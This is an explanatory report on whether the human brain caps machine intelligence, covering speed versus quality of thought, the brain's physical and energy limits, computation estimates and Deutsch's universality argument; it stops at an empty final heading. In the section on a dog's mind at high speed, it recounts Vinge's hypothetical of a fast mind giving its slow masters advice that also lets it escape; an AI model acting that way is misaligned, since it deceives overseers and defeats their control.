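# Whether the human brain limits machine intelligence, and what creativity needs besides speed

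## The question and its terms

Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether the human brain marks an upper limit on intelligence. Some think the most capable people are already at or near the highest level any thinker could reach, so a machine could outdo them only by working faster or remembering more. Others attribute the brain's limits to biological constraints that machines do not share, such as having to fit inside a skull and grow from a single cell.

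Much of the discussion goes back to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that his machine would design an even better one. If human intelligence is near the maximum, such a machine could surpass people only by thinking much faster, and its science would be human science done faster. If it is far below the maximum, machines might one day have ideas that no person could have had in any amount of time.

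### Three claims

Writers often treat three claims as one, though each needs a different argument. The strongest is that machines cannot reach human intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) named the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle as respected defenders of this claim. Penrose holds that mathematical insight is not computation, and Searle that a program can manipulate symbols without understanding them. Neither argument is about whether intelligence has a maximum. A weaker claim is that machines can reach human intelligence but not exceed it. The weakest is that they can exceed it, but only in speed and memory.

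A *human-level ceiling* would mean that no machine can be much more intelligent than the most capable humans, except in speed and memory. This report is about whether such a ceiling exists. The older dispute over whether machines can think at all is a separate question.

The claim that machines cannot exceed people in any way is hard to defend. If a machine could do everything a human mind does, engineers could presumably run it on faster hardware, and it would then exceed people in speed. The more interesting claim is therefore that machines can exceed people in speed and memory but in nothing else.

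Vinge wrote that if people can build a machine equal to a human, there is "little doubt" that they can build more intelligent ones shortly afterwards. Someone who believes that the human brain limits machine intelligence doubts that step, and Vinge gives no argument for it in that passage.

### What "more intelligent" could mean

The phrase can mean a higher position on a single scale. The most careful version comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 defined an agent's intelligence as its average performance over every task that a computer could in principle pose, with simple tasks counting for more. In symbols:

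Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, the sum runs over all computable tasks μ, V is the agent's expected reward in a task, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the task. A task whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's therefore counts about a thousandth as much.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use the score to picture machine intelligence as a continuum in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper whose authors include Legg and Hutter. People are somewhere along the continuum, and a theoretical best agent called AIXI is at the end. No computer can run AIXI or compute the score exactly, so nobody can calculate exactly how close people are to the end. Genewein and colleagues do not use the score literally, and they add that real systems may have jagged profiles, well above people on some tasks and below them on others.

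Jaggedness is a reason to describe intelligence as a profile of many abilities. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) illustrates the idea with two hypothetical systems on a wheel of 20 domains. One beats people in 17 domains. The other, a "savant", beats them in only two, much as a pocket calculator or a protein-folding program does. Almost everyone would call the first system more intelligent, but most pairs of minds are harder to rank.

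In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that no single scale can rank systems by intelligence without arbitrary choices. Anyone building such a scale has to sort all cognitive work into types, decide how much each type counts, measure a system on every type and combine the results, perhaps with a rule that gross incompetence at something important lowers the total. Two methods that are about equally plausible could give the same system very different scores, and nothing makes either method the right one. The objection also applies to the Legg–Hutter score, because the length of the shortest program for a task depends on the programming language, which someone has to choose.

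They argue that IQ tests do not justify the scale. Among people, skill at such puzzles may correlate with wider abilities. Language models, the text-predicting programs behind today's chatbots, can already score above the human average on these tests, but that alone reveals little about what else the models can do, because the correlation holds at best within our species.

The two philosophers, both at the University of California, Riverside, propose to call typical human thinking *familiar intelligence* and machine thinking *strange intelligence*. Familiarity measures how closely a mind resembles ours, not how good it is. A dog's mind, for example, is more familiar than an octopus's. Their main example of strange intelligence is programs that label images. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that no person sees a difference, yet a program that is otherwise good at recognising objects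 will name the wrong thing. Some critics took these errors as proof that such programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which fool people all the time but don't make anyone doubt that people are intelligent.

This seems right as an objection to ranking minds overall, but it is a weaker objection to asking whether machine intelligence has a ceiling. If one mind is at least as good as another at everything and much better at some things, every sensible weighting of abilities ranks it higher. The philosopher Nick Bostrom nearly describes such a mind when he defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". (Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it much more likely that machines will remain worse than people at some things.) Even without an overall ranking, one can compare performance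 at a single task. *Superhuman* here means better than the best humans at a stated task, not necessarily at others.

Scales and profiles both record how well a system performs. "More intelligent" can also mean quicker to learn, and the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Two equally strong chess players differ enormously in this sense if one needed a thousand games to reach that strength and the other needed a million. The player who needed fewer games has higher *sample efficiency*, which means needing less experience to reach a given level of skill. A machine might beat every living person at a task after more practice than anyone could fit into a lifetime. It would then have passed the human level in performance at that task, but it may be far below the human level in how efficiently it learns.

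### Speed, numbers and quality

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also distinguished three ways a system could outdo people. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) quote his definitions in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*. A *speed superintelligence* "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many general domains. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, compares these to a baker's options of baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

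A human-level ceiling rules out quality superintelligence but not speed superintelligence. Whether it rules out collective superintelligence is less clear. The reading group's guide suggests that a fast enough single mind could do anything a comparable collective can, at least as well, because it doesn't have to divide the task or spend effort on communication. The guide raises one possible exception, that people in a group have different knowledge and approaches, but mostly withdraws it because a single fast mind could also try different approaches at different times. If that is correct, a million cooperating machines of human ability would not be a counterexample to the ceiling, however much they got done.

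Someone who believes in the ceiling can accept most of the advantages that Genewein and colleagues list for digital minds: faster input and output, faster processing, more memory, exact copying, a move to better hardware, and the sharing of experience between copies. Memory is the least clear case. More storage need not change how a mind thinks, but a larger *working memory* might. Working memory holds the few items that a person can keep in mind and relate to one another at once. A machine that could relate hundreds of items at once might see connections that no person could, and it isn't obvious whether to count that as more memory or as better thinking. The physicist David Deutsch, who holds that machines can add only speed and memory, would presumably count it as memory.

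### A dog's mind at high speed

Vinge had distinguished speed of thought from quality of thought two decades before Bostrom's book. He used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind that is merely fast, and he thought even such a mind could be dangerous. His example was a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with helpful advice that would also lead to escape.

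"Strong superhumanity" would require more than faster thinking. Vinge illustrated the difference by imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed and asking, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a millionfold speed-up, those thousand years would take a little under nine hours. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, also distinguished an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence.

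Vinge plainly expects the answer to be no. If he is right, something in the way a dog's mind works keeps it from reaching the insight, however long it runs. He added in an aside that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first, so the limit he has in mind is in the wiring.

But the thought experiment only raises a question, and someone who believes in the ceiling can fully accept it. She can reply that people have crossed a threshold that dogs have not, perhaps through language or the ability to reason about anything, and that beyond it only speed and memory can improve. She then needs a reason to think there is only one such threshold. Her opponent also has trouble saying what a further threshold would be. Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like.

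### Noticing, guessing and choosing what to measure

Creative work is a natural place to look for a difference in quality. Under a common definition given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a product is creative if it is both new and valuable. The cognitive scientist Boden (2004), in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, adds that it must be surprising. These definitions describe the product but don't specify what its creator has to do. In research, much of the creator's work is noticing what does not fit, guessing why, and deciding what to look at next. Car repair involves the same things on a smaller scale.

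An *anomaly* is an observation that conflicts with what the accepted explanation leads one to expect. For example, suppose a car sometimes stalls on long drives and restarts half an hour later, and the garage's working explanation is a fuel pump that weakens as it gets hot. On a test drive the engine dies, and the mechanic sees the rev counter drop to zero at once, although the car is still rolling in gear and turning the engine over. This is an anomaly because an engine short of fuel usually stutters, and the rev counter falls gradually with it. The owner may have seen the same sudden drop a dozen times and made nothing of it, because he had no expectation about the rev counter.

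Next the mechanic guesses that a small sensor, which tracks the turning of the crankshaft, fails when hot. In this car the rev counter and the ignition both depend on that sensor, so its failure would make both cut out together. Her guess is a *hypothesis*, a proposed explanation or conjecture that someone can test or prove. She could draw thousands of hypotheses from a parts catalogue, one for every component that might have broken. Boden makes a similar remark about programs that combine ideas. A computer could go on producing new combinations "till Kingdom come", but it is harder to produce interesting ones. The mechanic's hypothesis is useful because it accounts for the needle and gives her something else to check.

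She still has to work out which measurement to take next before she has the data. Testing the fuel pressure with the engine cold is quick, but the reading would be normal whether the pump or the sensor was at fault, so she wouldn't learn which to replace. Warming the sensor with a hot-air gun while she watches its signal takes more work, but it is the better test because the signal would drop out only if the sensor was faulty.

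A mechanic with the same mind and ten times the speed would get through the parts catalogue sooner. She might still not understand what the gauge needle was showing her, and the engine would take just as long to heat up.

### New to whom?

The mechanic's diagnosis is new to her, though other mechanics have probably made it before. Boden calls an idea *psychologically creative* if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, and *historically creative* if, so far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the idea first, but the girl still deserves credit for it, unless an adult had been steering the conversation and supplying the parts of the comparison. Historians of science care most about historical creativity,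 but Boden thinks that to understand how a mind comes up with ideas, we should study psychological creativity, because the girl's achievement needs the same explanation whether or not anyone had the idea before her.

The proviso about the adult becomes a serious problem with machines. A *language model* is a neural network (a program with a very large number of adjustable values) that engineers train to predict text. They feed it passages, compare its prediction of each next fragment with the actual one, and adjust the values to make the actual one more probable. Often they train it further to reason at length and to use tools. Today's systems can memorise large parts of the internet, as Genewein and colleagues point out, so an idea that looks original may have been in the training text, whole or in pieces. A result that is new to the world at least cannot be a straight copy. Historical creativity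 therefore matters more in judging machines than Boden allows in the study of people.

An *agent* is a language model that acts in steps, using tools and reading the results. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a few lines of code. Other software runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. A language model without tools could suggest warming the sensor, while an agent connected to the right equipment could switch on the heat and read the signal.

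## The human brain's physical limits

The claim that intelligence cannot exceed the human level covers every possible thinker, but humans are the only known example at that level, and they think with a brain that weighs about 1.4 kilograms. Like any physical device, the brain is limited by the size of its components, its power supply and its maximum speed. A machine made of other materials need not share these limits, but whether it would also think better is harder to establish.

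### A specification

The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals. About 16 billion of them are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer on which language and planning depend, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*. Both numbers are rough. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the evidence doesn't justify such a precise total and reports estimates from 61 to 99 billion. One person may have twice as many cortical neurons as another.

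Neurons communicate in brief electrical pulses called spikes. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that an average neuron in the cortex fires a few spikes a second and that each spike carries about two bits of information. (A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) A transistor in an ordinary computer can switch billions of times a second. Spikes travel along thin fibres called axons, at speeds that physiology textbooks put between about one metre per second in the thinnest and about 100 in the thickest insulated ones. Light in an optical fibre travels roughly 200 million metres per second. By the estimate in *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*, the whole brain runs on 15 to 25 watts, about enough power for a dim light bulb.

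The brain's storage capacity is large by comparison. Zheng and Meister count about 10^14 synapses, the contacts between neurons, and allow five bits for each, which gives some 50 terabytes. They consider this a vast overestimate of what a brain needs to store. Someone who memorised ten bits a second, day and night for a hundred years, would take in less than four gigabytes.

The psychologist George Miller estimated in 1956 that people can hold only about seven items in working memory, give or take two, and Nelson Cowan later argued for about four. A single item can contain a lot of information, though. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) cites research from 1973 on "chunking", the grouping of familiar material into a single item, in which experts and novices had chunks of different sizes. A chess master, for example, may see one familiar formation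 in six pieces that a beginner sees separately. Expertise therefore lets people hold more information in mind without increasing the number of items they can hold. Whether pen and paper can make up for this limit is disputed.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister, two biologists at the California Institute of Technology, wanted to know how fast the whole system runs. They ask how uncertain an observer would be about what a person will do in the next second, and how much of that uncertainty matters to the person's task. Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy:

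H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the probability of action a, and the sum runs over all the actions that the person might take. Some of the variation between actions is only noise, which has to come off the total:

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

The second term is the uncertainty that remains for an observer who knows the whole context C, including the task and everything the person has done so far. It is zero for a typist who copies a manuscript without mistakes, because the manuscript determines every keystroke.

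The main example is a fast typist, who produces 120 words per minute, which is two words or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist works at about ten bits per second. The estimate ignores whether a keystroke takes 91 or 92 milliseconds, because the difference doesn't change the text. Typists rely on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when copying random characters.

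Slow fingers might explain the result, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate taking information in from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without seeing it. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, and one record holder inspected it for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. The rates in their full table run from about five bits per second, for memorising binary digits, to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. Ten bits per second is therefore a rough figure, but these differences are far smaller than the gap between sensory input and behaviour that they want to explain. Each of the six million cone cells in an eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, or 1.6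 gigabits per second in all, so the eye can take in about a hundred million bits for every one that affects behaviour.

Critics reply that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an objection from Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who think the limit holds for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which in their view occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system. For example, someone who walks over rough ground while talking constantly adjusts their muscles without thinking about it. However, Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025).

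Zheng and Meister consider a related objection, that people absorb a great deal of information unconsciously. They answer it with an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. The kittens saw lines with orientations spanning about 40 degrees instead of the full 180, so their brains learned log₂(180/40), or about two bits, from the stripes. This answers the objection about unconscious learning reasonably well, but it doesn't address walking.

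*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that all the estimates also come from people using their natural bodies on fixed tasks, so the estimates can't show what someone with a different output channel could do. Zheng and Meister expect little improvement. They predict that Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants, would communicate with a computer through an implant at about ten bits per second, and they suggest he could use a telephone instead.

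The rate has limited bearing on whether there is a ceiling, because it measures how fast someone chooses between outcomes, not how well. A typical chess position offers about 30 legal moves, so choosing one conveys about five bits whether the player is a grandmaster or a beginner. A machine that made the same choices a thousand times faster would be only a speed superintelligence.

The slowness doesn't seem to come from a lack of neurons. A model circuit of just 2,000 neurons reproduces many features of simple decisions, and the human prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning, contains enough neurons to run 5,000 fruit flies. Yet people follow one train of thought at a time, and even chess grandmasters consider their possible moves one after another. Zheng and Meister discuss the idea that we inherited this limit from early animals, whose nervous systems had to steer a single body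 towards food. They know of no convincing account of what in the brain causes it now. A machine has no such ancestry and could follow thousands of lines of thought at once, though someone who believes the human brain limits machine intelligence would presumably count that as more speed.

### Why evolution did not simply enlarge the brain

The best-known obstacle to a larger human brain is that a baby's head has to fit through the pelvis of a mother who walks upright. Even if evolution had found a way around that, the neuroscientists in Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* describe several other obstacles, of which wiring may be the worst.

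Signals take longer to cross a larger brain. Thicker axons carry them faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and adds only about 40 percent to its speed. Thicker axons also take up room, which pushes the neurons further apart and lengthens their connections. The corpus callosum is the bundle of axons between the two halves of the brain. According to Jan Karbowski, a computational neuroscientist, if it grew fast enough to keep the halves as well connected as before, with no extra delay, it would push them so far apart that the added distance would cancel the benefit.

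Real brains compromise by dividing into specialised areas with few long connections between them, and larger species have more of these areas. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi thinks this division mainly makes up for poor connections, though biologists used to take it for a mark of intelligence. The long connections seem to matter a great deal. When Edward Bullmore and his collaborators compared 29 healthy people, those whose brain areas communicated most directly and quickly had the best working memory.

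Energy is also a limit. The brain makes up 2 percent of an adult's weight but uses 20 percent of the calories the body burns at rest, and 65 percent in newborns. Communication accounts for 80 percent of the energy used in the cortex. A larger brain would need more food and produce more heat that the body would have to shed.

Primates partly avoid the physical limits that come with larger brains. In most mammals, neurons get bigger as the brain does, but in primates most neurons hardly grow, so they stay densely packed and close together. A rodent with 100 billion neurons, an older round estimate of the human total, would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms.

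Smaller neurons would save still more space, but they would be noisier. Neurons produce spikes with ion channels, protein valves that let charged atoms through the cell's membrane. Heat can open one of these valves at random. A stiffer valve would open by accident less often, but it would take more energy to operate. A stray opening rarely matters in a thick axon, where many channels must open to start a spike, but it can be enough to start one in a very thin axon. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his collaborators calculated that axons become hopelessly noisy at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres. He told Scientific American that the brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six accidental spikes a second, and that slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

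Two technical papers suggest that noise makes very small parts of neurons unreliable. *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* models individual channels and reports that axons thicker than 500 nanometres conduct spikes reliably, so the problem is confined to thinner ones. *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* reports a similar problem in other parts of the cell. Simulated compartments less than 2 micrometres across fired about 30 times a second with no input, and they had too little room for the mitochondria needed to power those spikes. Both results come from simulations, and according to the paper on thin axons, the measurements that could reveal such noise in living tissue are hard to make.

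Evolution is also constrained by how brains develop. A brain wires itself step by step in a growing embryo, as cells signal to one another and push against their neighbours, and evolution can only modify that process. The neurobiologist Heinrich Reichert compares this to building a battleship from altered aeroplane parts. Transistors also get noisy when they shrink, but engineers can replace them with a different technology.

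According to the neurobiologist Gerhard Roth, the circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory of events have the same basic arrangement in honeybees, octopuses, crows and intelligent mammals, although their brains look nothing alike. Since separate lineages arrived at the same arrangement, there may be little room to improve how neurons are arranged, but this tells us little about what other materials could do. Laughlin doubts there is a hard limit even for neurons. He thinks it more likely that each enlargement of the brain brings a smaller benefit than the one before.

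### Twenty watts at the thermodynamic limit

Physics itself is far less restrictive. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit of information has a minimum energy cost. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020) is about whether this principle applies to the brain's computation. The minimum is

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. Body temperature is about 310 kelvins, so erasing one bit costs at least 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10^-21 joules. A watt is one joule per second. With 20 watts, a device at body temperature could therefore erase at most

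20 / (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how much computation would be enough for a computer to perform tasks as well as a brain, which is slightly different from how much computation the brain does with its 20 watts. Carlsmith, then a research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, talked to more than 30 experts and compared four methods. He estimated what it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail, and he scaled up from programs that already imitate a part of the brain, such as the retina. He also used Landauer's principle to set an upper bound and, more briefly, considered how much information the brain's parts exchange.

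He measured computing in floating-point operations, each of which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a computer's version of scientific notation. He found estimates between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, and put the probability that a computer would need more than 10^21 at under 10 percent. He described these estimates as back-of-the-envelope work in an unsettled science.

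Erasing a bit is a much smaller step than an arithmetic operation, so dividing 7 × 10^21 by 10^15 to get seven million overstates how much more computation physics would allow on the same power. A computer multiplies two numbers through many simple logic steps, and ordinary logic steps lose information. An AND gate, for example, turns two input bits into one output bit, which isn't always enough to work out the inputs. If one multiplication erased a thousand bits (a round number for illustration), 20 watts would allow about 7 × 10^18 multiplications a second, which is still 7,000 times Carlsmith's middle figure and 70 times the top of his plausible range.

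Even this is not strictly a maximum, because a computer could in principle avoid erasing anything by keeping enough information to run every step backwards. Engineers can't reach it now, since ordinary computers use far more energy per operation than Landauer's minimum. But a computer can use more than 20 watts. Carlsmith noted that Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about a billion dollars, could perform about 4 × 10^17 operations per second in 2020.

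### Does more computation give more intelligence?

Fugaku's speed exceeded the top of Carlsmith's plausible range, but the computer was nothing like a human mind, so raw computation isn't sufficient. This is consistent with his estimate, which assumes that the computer has the right software. He warns that this software may be very hard to create.

Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, about three times the human average. But 251 billion were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, and only about six billion were elsewhere. The location of neurons and how they connect evidently matter as well as their number.

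Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, gives a more general reason for doubt in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016). He borrows Vinge's example of a speeded-up dog, which he says would still be unlikely to play chess. He accepts that the physical limits on an electronic machine are probably much higher than those on a brain, but suggests that intelligence might have other limits that emerge from its own complexity. He compares such limits to Dunbar's number. Among primates, brain size correlates with the size of social groups, and the correlation suggests that people can keep up only about 100 to 250 stable relationships, a limit not specified by any law of physics. Walsh sees no reason to think that human intelligence is close to a limit of this kind, but also little reason to think that the limit is far above us.

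In 2016 he expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years, so he isn't defending a human-level ceiling. He disputed the idea that their intelligence would then grow exponentially without limit. One of his arguments is that a system could improve itself forever and still gain only a limited amount. For example, each improvement might be half as large as the last, so that the total follows the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which never exceeds 2.

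The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy answered him a year later in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). He agrees that intelligence has limits but thinks they may be so remote that no machine will reach them in practice. He contrasts the halving series with 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, whose terms also shrink but whose sum eventually exceeds any number. Diminishing returns can therefore occur with or without a ceiling. Neither man has data showing which series progress in intelligence resembles.

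Yampolskiy is less persuasive about the dog. He points out that nobody has tried training a dog for thousands of years, and that an old Intel 286 processor, which is too slow to transcribe live speech, could do so if it ran fast enough. But that processor would be running a program that already works, whereas Vinge and Walsh doubt that a dog's brain has the right program.

Some tasks have a ceiling. Computer scientists have solved checkers, as Yampolskiy mentions, so a program that plays it perfectly has no room to improve. Mathematicians have proved that no program can solve every case of certain problems, however intelligent its designer. Many solvable problems, of every degree of difficulty, lie between these extremes, and a human-level ceiling would have to hold for those too.

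I think Walsh is right that physics doesn't guarantee that much greater intelligence than ours is possible. But the brain's known limits depend on things like the width of an axon and the supply of calories, and it would be a surprising coincidence if they had stopped human intelligence just below a limit that applies to every possible mind. The measurements don't rule out an explanation for such a coincidence. Chollet, for instance, argues that human intelligence is already close to the optimum, in which case a bigger brain would gain little.

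### Thinking under constraints

Thomas Griffiths, a psychologist and computer scientist at Princeton, argues in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) that the limits that hold human intelligence back also made it what it is. He considers limits on time, computation and communication.

Even a long life contains less than a million hours of experience, and early humans could not have survived if they had needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger. People therefore rely on strong *inductive biases*, which are influences on a learner's conclusions other than the data. Evolution presumably supplied many of these. A machine can often learn with weaker biases because its builders can give it more data. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on over 400 billion fragments of text, which Griffiths equates to more than 5,000 years of continuous speech.

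Because each person has only one brain, people also break problems into parts. The fastest human solvers of the Rubik's cube need around 50 moves. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred sequences and work through intermediate goals, such as completing one side. Researchers have used computers to show that 20 moves are always enough, but the shortest solutions form a huge table with little structure to explain them. Griffiths infers that people set subgoals because their computing power is limited, and that a machine with enough of it could plan a whole solution without them.

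People also cannot copy the contents of one brain into another, so they developed language, teaching and institutions that preserve what others have learned. *Living Together* (2017) measures this limit by dividing how much a system computes by how much it can communicate. The ratio is about 10 for a computer and 10^16 for a person. The human figure assumes that a brain performs 10^18 operations per second, which is above the range Carlsmith considers plausible. With his middle figure, the ratio would be 10^13, still far higher than the computer's.

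Griffiths concludes that machines without these constraints may have a different kind of intelligence, not necessarily more of it. The solutions in the Rubik's Cube table take fewer moves than any human solver's, but the human method fits in a short booklet, and many people would say it shows more understanding of the cube.

Some constraints would remain even with unlimited computing power. Griffiths mentions particle physics and cosmology, where data are scarce. A machine would have the same few observations as human researchers. To outperform them, it would need better inductive biases or better judgement about which observation to make next.

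## Deutsch's argument that machines can add only speed and memory

David Deutsch, one of the founders of quantum computing, thinks that no machine could ever understand something that people could not. He made the argument in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* and again when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in *David Deutsch*. In outline it runs:

1. The human brain is computationally universal, so with enough time and memory it could carry out any computation.
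2. People can create any explanation that any thinker could create.
3. Because a universal computer can run every program, better hardware can only give a thinker more speed or more memory.
4. People can add speed and memory to themselves, with the same technology that would make a machine faster.
5. No machine could therefore understand anything that people are unable, in principle, to understand.

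Deutsch's conclusion applies to people with whatever additions they might one day have. He doesn't claim that an unaided person could keep up with a machine.

### Running a program and understanding it

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a finite table of rules. He proved that one such machine could imitate all the others, given their rules on its tape. A device that can imitate all of these machines is *computationally universal*. A brain seems to qualify, at least with pencil and paper as the tape, since a patient person can follow Turing's rules by hand. *Turing Complete*, a set of lecture slides, mentions a proof that neurons could in theory run any Java program.

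No person or computer has unlimited memory, but Deutsch answers that limits of time and memory are separate from limits on what a device could compute if it had more of both. Computer scientists make the same distinction, so the claim that brains are universal computers is fairly safe. It is also weak, because a device can be universal without being intelligent. A machine with a couple of dozen rules can be universal, and the old Intel 286 that Yampolskiy mentioned would be too if it had enough memory.

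Deutsch agrees that software makes the difference. He told Patel that an ape could have a fully human intellect if someone made intricate changes to its neurons. He thought the ape's smaller memory wouldn't matter much, because people never use all of theirs at once. He added that the project would be highly immoral because it would create a person inside deficient hardware.

If Deutsch is right about apes, a universal brain can lack the program that makes people intelligent, and the human brain may likewise lack a better program. He could reply that people would then be able to run the better program too. But in his own example, a new person takes over the ape's brain and understands quantum theory, while the ape never does. Someone who ran a superior machine's program in their head might be in the same position as the ape, and someone who worked through it on paper might understand only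 the rules they were following. This resembles Searle's argument about programs and symbols.

### Is there only one threshold?

The argument therefore depends on the claim that people can explain anything. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, a sympathetic essay, derives this claim from the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute whatever any step-by-step method can. Deutsch is more careful in his book, where he treats explaining as a further kind of universality that a computer has only with the right program. He guesses that humans acquired it in a single jump and that any true artificial intelligence would have to make the same jump. He allows for intermediate levels but knows of "no plausible argument" for them, so he tentatively assumes there are none.

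This is Deutsch's reason for thinking that no further threshold lies above the human one, and he presents part of it as a guess.

Patel challenged this argument with the example of a cat that works out how to open a door by jumping onto the handle, without having seen another cat do it. He suggested that if the cat has a limited form of creativity, people might too. Deutsch replied that the cat has none. Its genes contain a very sophisticated program for dealing with unfamiliar surroundings, much as a wolf chasing a rabbit can avoid trees it has never seen. He said a dog stuck in a bush can only shake itself, because it has no concept of making things briefly worse to get out. Telling a campfire story about a wolf takes less sophisticated programming than the wolf's hunt, he argued, yet no animal can do it.

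This is a reasonable explanation of how an animal could be skilled without being creative. But it doesn't show that creativity is all or nothing, let alone that no form of it goes beyond human creativity.

Patel also cited a survey finding that more than a fifth of American adults struggle with tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could all learn quantum computing. Deutsch said yes, apart from people with brain damage. He compared the adults who struggle to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn, and to his own relatives, who had never wanted to speak certain languages but learned them quickly once they had to migrate.

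Patel then brought up identical twins raised in different families, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that parents might respond, perhaps without noticing, to some unknown trait that twins share, and that this treatment might affect their scores. The same explanation could be given for almost any inherited ability, so it is a poor one by the standard Deutsch applies elsewhere. His argument about hardware doesn't depend on it, though, because the argument still holds if genes affect intelligence through speed and memory.

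### When "in principle" means never

Deutsch concedes that some calculations would take anyone longer than the age of the universe. His example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of places.

Suppose a delivery driver has 20 parcels to drop off. She can visit the addresses in 20 × 19 × 18 × … × 1 different orders, or about 2.4 × 10^18. If she checked one order a second to find the shortest route, she would need about 77 billion years, more than five times the age of the universe. *Computability* is about whether some method would eventually give the answer, and checking every order would. *Complexity* is about how many steps a method takes and how quickly that number grows with the size of the problem. A machine that checked a billion orders a second would finish in 77 years, but with five more parcels it would need about 490 million years.

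A better method makes more difference than a faster machine. In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published one that builds up routes stop by stop. For every group of addresses and every possible last stop in that group, it keeps only the shortest route found so far. Planning a route for twenty parcels then takes roughly 20² × 2^20 steps, or 420 million, so the driver could finish by hand in about 13 years, with some 20 million entries in her notebook. The method saves as much time as a machine nearly six billion times faster would.

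The difference between a driver who knows this method and one who doesn't is not speed or memory. Deutsch could correctly point out that two people invented it and that others can learn it, but his conclusion is only that people could understand any method a machine came up with. Suppose a machine regularly produced methods that people could follow afterwards but would have taken ten thousand years to find. Deutsch could say the machine was merely faster, and most people would call it a better thinker, but the choice of words seems to make no practical difference.

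Quantum computing, Deutsch's own field, also shows that a difference in speed can decide which problems a machine can solve in practice. The physicist Howard Barnum (2012), in a review of *The Beginning of Infinity*, credits Deutsch with demonstrating that quantum interference can make a computer more powerful than a classical one. An ordinary computer could eventually compute anything a quantum computer can, but with the best known methods, it would need so many more steps to factor very large numbers that in practice it would never finish.

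Deutsch's remedy is for people to augment themselves. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, he told Patel, people can use that computer, or its technology, to think just as fast. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain so easily. Fast computers might also arrive before brain augmentation, since they need no connection to living tissue. If people act on only about ten bits a second, as Zheng and Meister estimate, a computer attached from outside would spend most of its time waiting for input. Engineers would have to speed up the thinking itself, perhaps by replacing parts of the brain, and nobody knows how to do that.

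### What a notebook adds

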